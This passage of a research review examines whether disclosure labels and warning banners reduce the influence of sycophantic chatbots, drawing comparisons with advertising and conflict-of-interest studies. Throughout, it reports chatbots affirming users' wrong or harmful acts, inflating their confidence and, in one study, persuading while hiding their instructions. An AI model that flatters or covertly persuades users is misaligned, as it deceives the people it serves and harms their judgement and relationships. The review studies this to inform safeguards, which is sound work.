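The researchers lied about there being an AI, so this was not an open-label placebo. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in it, but the effect on speed didn't depend on whether they had. The improvement was also tiny, and a letter-recognition task is very different from a conversation about someone's poem. The more useful result is that people's general faith in AI outweighed a specific warning about the system they were using. That would help to preserve the benefits of encouragement, but it could also keep users confident in a chatbot's bad judgement.

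A second study suggests that the warning failed partly because people hadn't absorbed it. Kloft and colleagues gave the discouraging description to 90 people online and made about half of them answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those people expected to get about as many answers right with the AI as without it, while the others expected to get more right with it. Even those who had passed the test thought the AI would make them somewhat faster. One participant, who had read that the system made people perform worse, had "no doubt that this one will do the same" as other AI models and improve performance.

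## What advertising and conflict-of-interest disclosures have achieved

Many people who read a discouraging description of an AI system took it in only when researchers tested them on it. Advertising researchers have a similar problem getting people to take in the word "Sponsored". They have long studied whether such labels help people resist paid messages, and other researchers have studied whether people are better able to resist advice when advisers disclose that they stand to gain from it.

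### From seeing a label to resisting a message

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people use what they know about persuasion when someone tries to persuade them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) explains that this *persuasion knowledge* covers common marketing tactics and what marketers hope to achieve with them.

Suppose a footballer posts a photo of himself drinking coffee from a branded cup. To a fan, this looks like a glimpse of his morning. If she realises that the coffee company paid him, the same photo takes on a different meaning. For the word "Sponsored" to protect her, several things have to happen:

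1. She notices the label.
2. She understands that it means the post is an advertisement.
3. She recognises that someone is trying to change what she thinks or buys.
4. She decides how to respond.

She might distrust the post, or she might decide that footballers are entitled to earn money and that the coffee looks good. The model allows for both. Recognising someone's motive also takes some mental effort. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of research notes on the model, mentions work by Campbell and Kirmani in which people's suspicions depended on how easily a motive came to mind and how much attention they had to spare. The hurried readers of the department-store leaflet had little attention to spare and little to bring a motive to mind.

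### What sponsorship labels change

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 data sets on labels for product placements, sponsored blogs and similar material. It reported correlations, which the table also gives as d, assuming that half the participants saw a label.

| Response | Correlation with disclosure | Approximate d |
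|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Recognising the brand afterwards | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Recalling the brand's name | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Credibility of the message or source | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise support the brand | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.05 |

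Labels are moderately good at helping people recognize advertisements. They slightly lower people's opinion of the brand and have almost no average effect on what people intend to do.

Eisend and colleagues also modelled how one response leads to another. Recognising that something was an advertisement made people remember the brand better, but they liked it less only when they understood the intent to persuade. A label that only identifies something as an advertisement may therefore simply make the brand more memorable.

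The model also shows why the effects are so small. In standardised units, a label raised people's understanding of the intent by 0.26, and each unit of understanding lowered their attitude to the brand by 0.33. Multiplying these gives a fall of about 0.09. Even a label that raised understanding twice as much would lower attitudes by only about 0.17. These figures are rough, because some links in the model rest on only three or four correlations. People who already dislike a brand may also be quicker to suspect its motives, which would make the true effect of understanding even smaller.

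The effect of a label depends on its wording. Labels that mentioned the intent to persuade had a correlation of 0.45 with understanding that intent, compared with 0.20 for other labels, although the first figure is based on only six estimates. These labels did not lower attitudes to the brand significantly more than other labels did. Labels containing the word "advertising" helped people recognise advertisements and barely changed credibility, while other labels lowered it. Perhaps people gave advertisers some credit for being frank.

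The timing of a label may matter more. Labels shown after the content had a correlation of −0.35 with attitude to the brand, compared with −0.05 for labels shown earlier. For credibility, the correlations were −0.42 and −0.01. Readers may feel cheated if they learn that a company paid for a blog post only after they have enjoyed it. A banner that stays above a chat from the beginning is timed like the earlier labels, which changed opinions least.

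The effect of labels on attitudes to brands also weakened over the years, although labels continued to help people recognise advertising. People may have got used to seeing labels, or come to regard sponsorship as normal. Children and teenagers, who arguably need the help more, benefited less than adults. The correlation between labels and recognising advertising was only 0.02 for children and teenagers, compared with 0.30 for adults.

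### Labels that people miss or don't need

In *This Post Is Sponsored*, Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017) showed 409 people in the Netherlands a Facebook feed containing a picture of David Beckham drinking Illy coffee. The post appeared to come from either Beckham or Illy, with or without the word "Sponsored" under the name. Participants could look at the feed for as long as they liked.

Of the 225 people whose feed included the label, 59% didn't recognise it when the researchers showed it to them afterwards. The share who had noticed it may be even lower than the remaining 41%, because 8% of people whose feed had no label claimed to have seen one. Boerman and colleagues say such low awareness is typical of disclosure research, including research on native advertising, which imitates the content around it. In *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, Boerman and Van Reijmersdal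 reviewed 21 studies and also found that few people notice disclosures, but those who do are better at recognising persuasion.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the post was advertising. The table leaves out those who missed the label or thought they saw one when there was none.

| Who posted the picture | No label | Label that people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| David Beckham | 4.98 | 6.07 |
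| Illy | 6.07 | 6.13 |

The label made Beckham's post look as commercial as Illy's did without one. The label made no clear difference to Illy's post, since people already know that a coffee company posts pictures of coffee to sell it. Recognising Beckham's post as advertising led people to distrust it more, and those who distrusted it were less willing to like or share it.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Facebook users who notice labels may also be better at spotting advertisements without them. Boerman and colleagues tested for this selection effect statistically and found no sign of it. But people who missed the label gave the post an average of 5.34, a little below the 5.52 from people who correctly said there was no label. We would expect this difference if less observant people were more likely to miss the label.

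Comparing everyone whose feed had the label with everyone whose feed didn't avoids the problem. Across both versions of the post, the first group averaged about 5.65 and the second about 5.52, a difference of 0.13 points (d of roughly 0.1). Requiring a label has this smaller effect, because the law can't make anyone read the label.

Extra instruction may make disclosure labels more effective. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) found that a label alone was sometimes not enough to alert people. The label produced more distrust when a separate message had already prompted people to think about persuasion, or when they already knew more about the media.

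### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

People can't act on a small grey label they don't notice. Disclosures in conflict-of-interest research are usually much harder to miss. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the details.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. Others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and then suggest a value to an estimator. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of these two groups learned about the conflict from a note in large, bold,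 underlined type just below the suggestion.

| Average per jar | Shared interests | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
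| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators seem to have discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but only by about $2.50, while the advisers' suggestions rose by $4. The estimators' errors grew and their earnings fell. The evidence is firmer for the advisers than for the estimators, because the extra discounting (p = 0.11) and the lower earnings (p = 0.052) could be due to chance.

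The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16. People tended to underestimate the coins, so inflated advice pushed the average in the right direction, even though individual guesses missed by more. Cain acknowledges this problem and describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses in Pittsburgh from much better information. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested $255,394. This time, disclosure clearly made estimators discount the advice, but *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict. Later studies have supported the result for advisers more consistently than the result for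 the people they advise.

The advisers' behaviour has two main explanations. In *strategic exaggeration*, advisers expect people to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate. In *moral licensing*, advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). According to Loewenstein and colleagues' summary, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back because they thought obvious exaggeration would backfire. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, since people judged it less unethical to mislead someone after disclosing a conflict.

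The estimators' difficulty is easier to understand. Even if they know that an adviser wants a high guess, they don't know how much to subtract. Through an effect called *anchoring*, a suggested number also tends to pull people's estimates towards it, even when they know it is worthless.

Cain's dissertation describes an experiment he ran with Don Moore to test whether a warning could weaken the pull of a suggested answer. They asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. One group read that the person suggesting the answer wanted them to answer too high, a second that he wanted them to answer too low, a third only that he might be trying to influence them, and a fourth that the number was random. The suggestions moved students' answers by about 0.7 standard deviations, and none of the four notices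 made a significant difference. The vague notice roughly resembles a behaviour warning, and the two specific ones an intent disclosure. Guessing a population is very different from judging one's own conduct, but in both cases a person can know that a claim is biased without knowing what to believe instead.

### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

Disclosure can also make people more likely to take bad advice that they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice lotteries. Nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred the first, but some advisers would get a prize only if the chooser picked the second.

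When these advisers recommended the worse lottery without disclosing their interest, 53% of choosers took it. With disclosure, 81% did. Choosers who received the disclosure were less inclined to think the adviser had put the chooser's interests first, and they were less pleased with their choice. But they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. The effect persisted with larger prizes. In a second experiment, disclosure raised the share who followed the bad advice from 36% to 82%. Disclosure lowered trust in the advice, as intended, but made people more likely to follow it.

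The pressure depended on who made the disclosure. In a third experiment, 84% of choosers followed bad advice when the adviser told them about the conflict, but only 52% did when they read about it privately in their instructions. Letting people decide in private or change their minds later also reduced the pressure. In the first experiment, almost the same share of choosers who knew nothing about the conflict had followed bad advice. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different people and slightly different prizes, but it suggests the private notice avoided the harm of disclosure without providing much protection. A banner above a chat is closer to the private notice. Most users probably don't feel they owe a chatbot their agreement, although some who are attached to a companion chatbot might.

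Other researchers have looked for conditions in which disclosure works better. Loewenstein and colleagues mention experiments in which it helped to let people punish biased advisers or get many rounds of feedback. They doubt that either is practical when bias is hard to detect. In their own research, a second opinion helped only if people got both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had a conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

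Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure appears most effective in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that an adviser is lying. Outside the laboratory, an adviser may be only slightly biased and unaware of it. A chatbot's flattery is similarly hard to spot, because an affirming reply can consist entirely of reasonable points that favour the user.

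Experts don't seem to do much better. In *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John et al. (2019) randomly decided whether 885 reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal would see the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. Lab Manager's *Study* reports that the statements had no effect on reviewers' recommendations, even for papers whose authors had conflicts. Perhaps the reviewers were confident they could judge the research on its merits, or perhaps, like the estimators, they didn't know how much to mark it down.

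### Two conditions for a notice to work

A notice can't change anyone's mind directly unless that person notices it, and it can't inform anyone who already knows what it says. Suppose a share *n* of users notice a notice and a share *k* already know its content. If the two are unrelated, the share who could learn something from it is

n × (1 − k)

In the political chatbot experiment, nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so only about 2% could have learned anything from the identity label, even if everyone had noticed it. If learning that the chatbot was an AI had halved its influence on them, the average shift of 12.6 points would have fallen by about 0.13 points, far too little for the experiment to detect.

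Researchers can estimate the share *n* by asking people afterwards whether they saw the notice. They can also ask a group that had no notice, to see how many claim to have seen one anyway. They can estimate the share *k* by asking the group without a notice what they believe about the chatbot. For a behaviour warning, they can ask whether people expect the chatbot to agree with them when they are wrong. Asking only whether chatbots flatter people isn't enough, because someone might believe that in general and still think her own chatbot is honest with her.

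Meeting both conditions makes an effect possible but doesn't guarantee one. The estimators in the coin-jar experiment had a prominent note containing information they could hardly have guessed, and they still didn't correct enough.

### How praise differs from an advertisement

An advertisement usually promotes whoever paid for it. If a label makes someone distrust the motives of a coffee brand like Illy, her opinion of the brand falls, which is the opinion the advertisement was meant to improve. But when a chatbot praises a user's poem, she can lower her opinion of the chatbot without changing her opinion of the poem. Labels may therefore affect people's beliefs about themselves even less than they affect attitudes to brands, where their effects are small.

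People also have less reason to resist praise than advertising. Doubting an advertisement can save someone money, but doubting a compliment means giving up something pleasant, and if the compliment concerns a quarrel, she may have to face the possibility that she behaved badly. Advertisements can also provoke resistance because people dislike feeling steered, whereas a user who is told "you did nothing wrong" can go on doing what she already intended to do.

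Most persuasion knowledge is about sellers. People learn from childhood why shops want them to buy things, but they have had only a few years to learn why a chatbot would compliment their writing. Users might therefore learn more from a warning that explains why chatbots flatter people than from the word "Sponsored" on a coffee company's ad.

Finally, a banner on the user's screen need not be part of the chatbot's input, so it need not lead the chatbot to exaggerate as the advisers did. But the company that built the chatbot knows about the banner. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when health and safety disclosures have helped, they have more often done so by changing the behaviour of those who had to make them than by changing the behaviour of the audience. A company that must tell users its chatbot may flatter them might be embarrassed into reducing the flattery. It might also feel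 free to keep flattering users because it has warned them, much as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment felt free to exaggerate.

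## Warning labels on chatbots that affirm their users

A warning can protect people from a flattering chatbot only if the flattery would otherwise have changed their minds. Cheng and colleagues tested whether flattery has this effect in three experiments with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026. They had first found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Even when people described harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time on average.

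In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from Reddit in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the other users. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed those ratings, compared with the disapproving ones.

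| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, advice labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, though still substantial, when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. The published confidence intervals imply a d of about 0.63 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for making amends.

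Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although participants risked nothing by apologising in an imagined quarrel.

Whether the reply took people's side affected how right they felt and whether they would make amends, but a warmer tone made no significant difference to either. People also preferred the chatbot that took their side. In the live chat, they trusted it more, rated its replies higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again.

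These figures probably overstate the effect of affirmation alone. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so the 1.03-point gap combines any confidence that approval added with any that disapproval took away. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, explaining that people often read neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a more neutral comparison. Some of the 3,285 participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with a chatbot that either validated or questioned their views, while others chatted about cats and dogs. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, reports that the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones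 did the opposite. The validating chatbots also raised people's opinion of themselves on several desirable traits.

In the last of these experiments, some chatbots gave facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. A user who has learned to be wary of compliments may therefore still accept a selective list of facts.

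Participants tended to see the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants also often called an affirming chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and 12 noticed no difference. Many of those interviewed attributed any difference to how they had worded their questions. A warning about flattery would therefore tell many users something they don't know, unlike an identity label.

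### The same advice from a person or a machine

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments also varied what people believed about the source. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. On seven-point scales, those participants rated the adviser's quality 0.64 points higher than the others did, their likelihood of returning 0.67 points higher, and their moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity) 1.09 points higher.

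The label made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly change how far an affirming reply moved them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that disclosing AI authorship doesn't diminish the advice's persuasive impact. That conclusion is a little too strong, because in an experiment of this size the label would have had to change the 1.55-point effect by about half a point for the difference to be statistically significant. The label could have removed a quarter of the effect undetected.

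Still, moral trust fell sharply while influence did not visibly fall. This is a problem for the argument that praise matters because of the regard behind it, at least when the praise is about who was right. If people needed a human's approval to feel vindicated, an AI's approval should have had much less effect on them.

### When an agreeable chatbot moves people the other way

Agreeable chatbots don't always push people further in the direction they were already going. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists often study. In one, the participant has some money and decides how much to send to someone else. She first says whether she is leaning towards sending a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing. She then talks to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic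 version, or neither, and makes her decision.

The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the gap to widen. The gap narrowed at least marginally in 10 of the 30 tasks, widened in one, and showed no clear change in the rest.

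With the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference in how often it raised supporting and opposing arguments rose to 59 points. The gap narrowed less as a result, but it was still not significantly wider than with no chatbot. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests there is a limit to how much agreement they want.

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots that influenced users in different directions, so they did not measure how using a chatbot differs from deciding alone. They also read Rathje and colleagues' results as showing that standard models did not affect political attitudes, and that only the deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable versions sometimes did. Both points are fair, and they make it harder to say how much harm an ordinary chatbot does.

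But a quarrel differs from most of the 30 tasks because the chatbot's only information about it is what the user has typed. A chatbot can list risks that someone choosing investments hadn't considered, but it can't tell the user who left her friend out of a trip how the friend heard about it. Conlon and Schwardmann found more narrowing when the chatbot stated more objective facts, so there may be little narrowing when it has few to offer.

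Other results are less reassuring about ordinary chatbots. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave people a puzzle with a hidden rule to discover, and unmodified chatbots inflated their confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic ones did. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbot personas and found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the ordinary chatbot, though the evidence for a difference was borderline. People were least satisfied with the objective persona.

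Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and allow for it, so only an unusual amount of flattery has much effect. In their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than other people did. If they are right, a warning would mostly help newcomers, because regular users already know that chatbots tend to agree with them. This seems at odds with people calling affirming chatbots unbiased, but people may allow for flattery when deciding how to invest and still take it at face value when it's about them.

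### Three banners above one chatbot

Cheng and colleagues suggested in their *Science* paper that transparency cues or lessons about sycophancy might help people judge how far to trust a chatbot. Four of the paper's six authors then joined Ibrahim and colleagues in a study that put warnings on a chatbot. The team recruited 2,800 people online and analyzed data from 2,610. Each had been in a dispute similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and discussed it with the chatbot over eight turns.

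One group saw no banner, and another saw the identity label. A third saw a short warning that the chatbot may agree with people even when they are wrong. The fourth saw a longer warning, which added that this harms relationships and well-being. Each banner stayed above the chat throughout the conversation.

Participants then rated the chatbot and answered questions about the dispute. The next table compares the effects of the two warnings with the effects of affirmation. All figures are values of d, and those for affirmation are approximate conversions from Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment.

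| Outcome | Affirming chatbot compared with disapproving one | Shorter warning compared with no banner | Longer warning compared with no banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | – | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Quality of replies | +0.33 | No clear change | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
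| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | – | No clear change | No clear change |
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.26 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The identity label did nothing detectable to any of these outcomes. That agrees with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment.

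The warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, and moral trust fell most. This makes sense because agreeing with people even when they are wrong is more a failure of honesty than of ability. The shorter warning undid about two-thirds of the gain in moral trust that affirmation produces, and about half of the gain in likelihood of returning. These comparisons are rough because they combine two experiments with different participants.

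Neither warning made people feel noticeably less understood, validated or cared for, with all differences 0.07 or smaller. The six questions used to measure this came from Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment, in which people who thought Bing Chat had written to them felt less heard than people who thought a person had (d = 0.49). Telling chatbot users that they were talking to a chatbot made almost no difference. People in the earlier experiment evidently felt less heard because they thought the writer wasn't human, which people who open a chatbot have already accepted.

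Of the four views, this pattern best fits the one that people discount the source but are affected anyway. Participants' trust fell, but they felt just as well understood and remained about as sure that they were right. Their lower reported likelihood of returning also fits, but Ibrahim and colleagues overstate this result by calling it reduced dependence. A participant who rates her likelihood of returning slightly lower after one conversation may still use her usual chatbot that evening.

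### How much the null result rules out

The most important result in the experiment is that the warnings failed to change people's minds about their disputes, but this result is less certain than it first appears. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to count a banner as having no meaningful benefit only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below an improvement of d = 0.15, and as beneficial if the whole interval lay above zero. An interval could also meet neither condition.

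In the table below, an improvement means feeling less in the right or being more willing to make amends. The verdicts come from applying the rule to the published intervals.

| Outcome and banner | Estimated improvement (d) | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right, identity label | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | On the limit |
| In the right, shorter warning | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Undecided |
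| In the right, longer warning | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Undecided |
| Make amends, identity label | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No meaningful benefit |
| Make amends, shorter warning | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Undecided |
| Make amends, longer warning | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | No meaningful benefit |

By the researchers' own rule, the results don't establish that either warning failed to make people less sure they were right. The paper is accurate in saying that the warnings don't "reliably" reduce sycophancy's influence. Its title, which says that labels shift perceptions but not influence, claims more than the intervals support.

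The two warnings share most of their wording, so it is reasonable to average them. If the groups were equal in size, the average reduction in feeling right was about 0.085, with an interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.18. This could be a small real benefit or chance. For willingness to make amends, the average increase was about 0.03, with an interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.12, which falls below the limit. The evidence that warnings don't help is therefore stronger for willingness to apologise than for self-righteousness.

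An estimate of 0.08 would have counted as below the limit if each group had included about 1,600 people instead of about 650. Asking participants how right they felt both before and after the chat would also have helped, because much of the variation in their answers must have come from the disputes themselves.

The contrast between perception and influence also looks weaker when the two estimates are compared. The shorter warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 (p = 0.035) and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 (p = 0.15). Only the first result is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so the data don't show that the warning affected perceived objectivity more than the feeling of being in the right.

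Such a small fall in perceived objectivity shouldn't be expected to change beliefs much. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with human and AI labels, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, by an estimated 0.72 points on the seven-point scale. Suppose that this figure applies to a full standard deviation of perceived objectivity, and that seeing an adviser as objective does make people easier to sway. A warning that lowers perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations would then lower people's sense of being right by about 0.08 points, which is a d of about 0.05. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment was far too small to detect that. A warning that lowered perceived objectivity much more than these banners did might also change beliefs.

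The value of a small benefit depends on what it is compared with. An improvement of 0.20, the most favourable value in any of the intervals, would undo about a third of the 0.63 difference between the affirming and disapproving chatbots. But if half of that difference arose because the disapproving chatbot lowered people's confidence, the affirming one raised it by only about 0.3, and the same improvement would undo nearly two-thirds of that increase. The more likely improvement of 0.08 or 0.09 would undo between an eighth and a little over a quarter, depending on which comparison is used.

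Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't measure how much of people's confidence came from the affirmation and how much they had brought with them, because every participant talked to the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o, with no even-handed chatbot for comparison. The experiment also doesn't show how a warning would affect people's responses to an even-handed chatbot. If the warning made people trust that chatbot less and so ignore its criticism, it could leave them worse off.

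The chatbot's instructions may have made it especially hard for a warning to increase users' willingness to make amends. The instructions barred it from suggesting any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked. A user who began to have doubts after reading the banner would have had to raise the subject herself, and the chatbot would then have answered on the assumption that she had done nothing wrong.

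The averages are also hard to interpret because some participants had presumably behaved well in their disputes, and a good warning should not have changed their opinion of themselves. If half were in the wrong and the warning worked only on them, an average improvement of 0.08 would mean an improvement of about 0.16 among that half. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their imagined quarrels by choosing cases in which Reddit users had blamed the poster, but nobody has judged who was at fault in the participants' own disputes.

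The experiment also covers only one conversation, and affirmation may have other effects on people who seek it repeatedly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tracked such effects over time.

### Stronger warnings and political conversations

A one-sentence warning above a chat window is a weak way to teach users about flattery. A stronger warning could show them the same chatbot approving of other people, including some who had plainly behaved badly. That would come closer to showing users that its approval doesn't depend on what they have done, and they should find it harder to feel singled out afterwards.

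A demonstration like this could also test whether a chatbot's influence depends on how objective people think it is. Suppose the demonstration lowered perceived objectivity by half a standard deviation, several times as much as Ibrahim and colleagues' banners did. Under the same assumptions as before, people's sense of being right would fall by about 0.36 points (d ≈ 0.2), which an experiment as large as theirs would probably detect. If that sense didn't fall, there would be much stronger evidence that people can see a chatbot as less objective without being less influenced by it.

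Warnings about sycophantic chatbots seem to have worked no better in political conversations than in personal ones. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence these chatbots cause. In misinformation research, inoculation means showing people a manipulative technique in advance so that they can recognise and resist it. It works best when the technique is recognisable, but a chatbot that agrees with someone's politics may just seem well informed.

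However, politics itself doesn't explain the failure. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a general warning about AI persuasion cut the change in people's political views by roughly half when chatbots argued against those views instead of affirming them.

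## Why warnings seem to weaken political persuasion more than affirmation

Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked better than the flattery warnings because people resist a chatbot that argues with them and relax with one that agrees. But the experiments also differed in what the notices revealed, how people encountered them and how the researchers expressed the results.

### Two notices that worked

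In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with the chatbot for two to six rounds. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with an identity label. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who also saw the intent disclosure.

That disclosure was hard to ignore because the card quoting the chatbot's instructions stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift in opinion by 6.77 points (95% interval 4.36 to 9.19), after adjusting for people's starting views.

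About 79% of those who saw the disclosure remembered it afterwards. If it affected only those people, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points, or roughly two-thirds of the chatbot's usual effect.

People who saw the disclosure stayed engaged in the conversation. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label (3.4 against 3.0), and 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1%. They also found the conversation more manipulative than people who saw only the identity label did, but were not significantly angrier.

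The card revealed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. Learning that the chatbot was told to hide its aim might make people wary, whatever the aim was. The affirming chatbot used by Ibrahim and colleagues was also told not to disclose its instructions, but none of their banners mentioned this.

Orchinik and Rand used a more general notice. Before the chat, people read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the change in their views by 1.81 points. In another, 1,216 talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether murderers should face the death penalty. The warning reduced the change in their views by 3.23 points, but this effect was only marginally significant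 (p = 0.053).

Some people in the Grok experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. This more specific warning reduced the change by 3.50 points, hardly more than the general warning did. But the published test implies an interval of about three points either side of the difference between the two warnings, so disclosing the chatbot's side could have made the warning nearly twice as effective, or far less effective.

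Neither experiment suggests that a warning must lower trust to work. Orchinik and Rand's participants trusted generative AI about as much after a warning as without one (a difference of 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance). Ibrahim and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with lower trust and no clear change in belief. The results don't conflict, because Ibrahim and colleagues asked about trust in one chatbot and Orchinik and Rand asked about AI in general. But a fall in trust is evidently a poor guide to whether a warning has protected anyone.

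Identity labels do little to weaken political persuasion, with or without a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who found that labelling static persuasive messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. They also cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that dialogues were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. The notices that did weaken political persuasion told people that the chatbot might be trying to change their minds.

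### Points, standard deviations and shares

The contrast between politics and quarrels depends partly on the unit. Orchinik and Rand's headline figure is a 48.1% reduction, but on the original scale their warnings prevented only 2.06 points of change. In the UK experiment, people's final attitudes had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the Americans' answers were equally spread out, the warnings' effect was

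2.06 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations.

Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings lowered people's feeling of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. So the political and flattery warnings may have changed beliefs by almost the same amount, even though only the political ones were reported to work. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect more easily because they asked for people's views both before and after the chat. If their participants' answers had a standard deviation of only 20 points, the effect would still be small, at 0.10.

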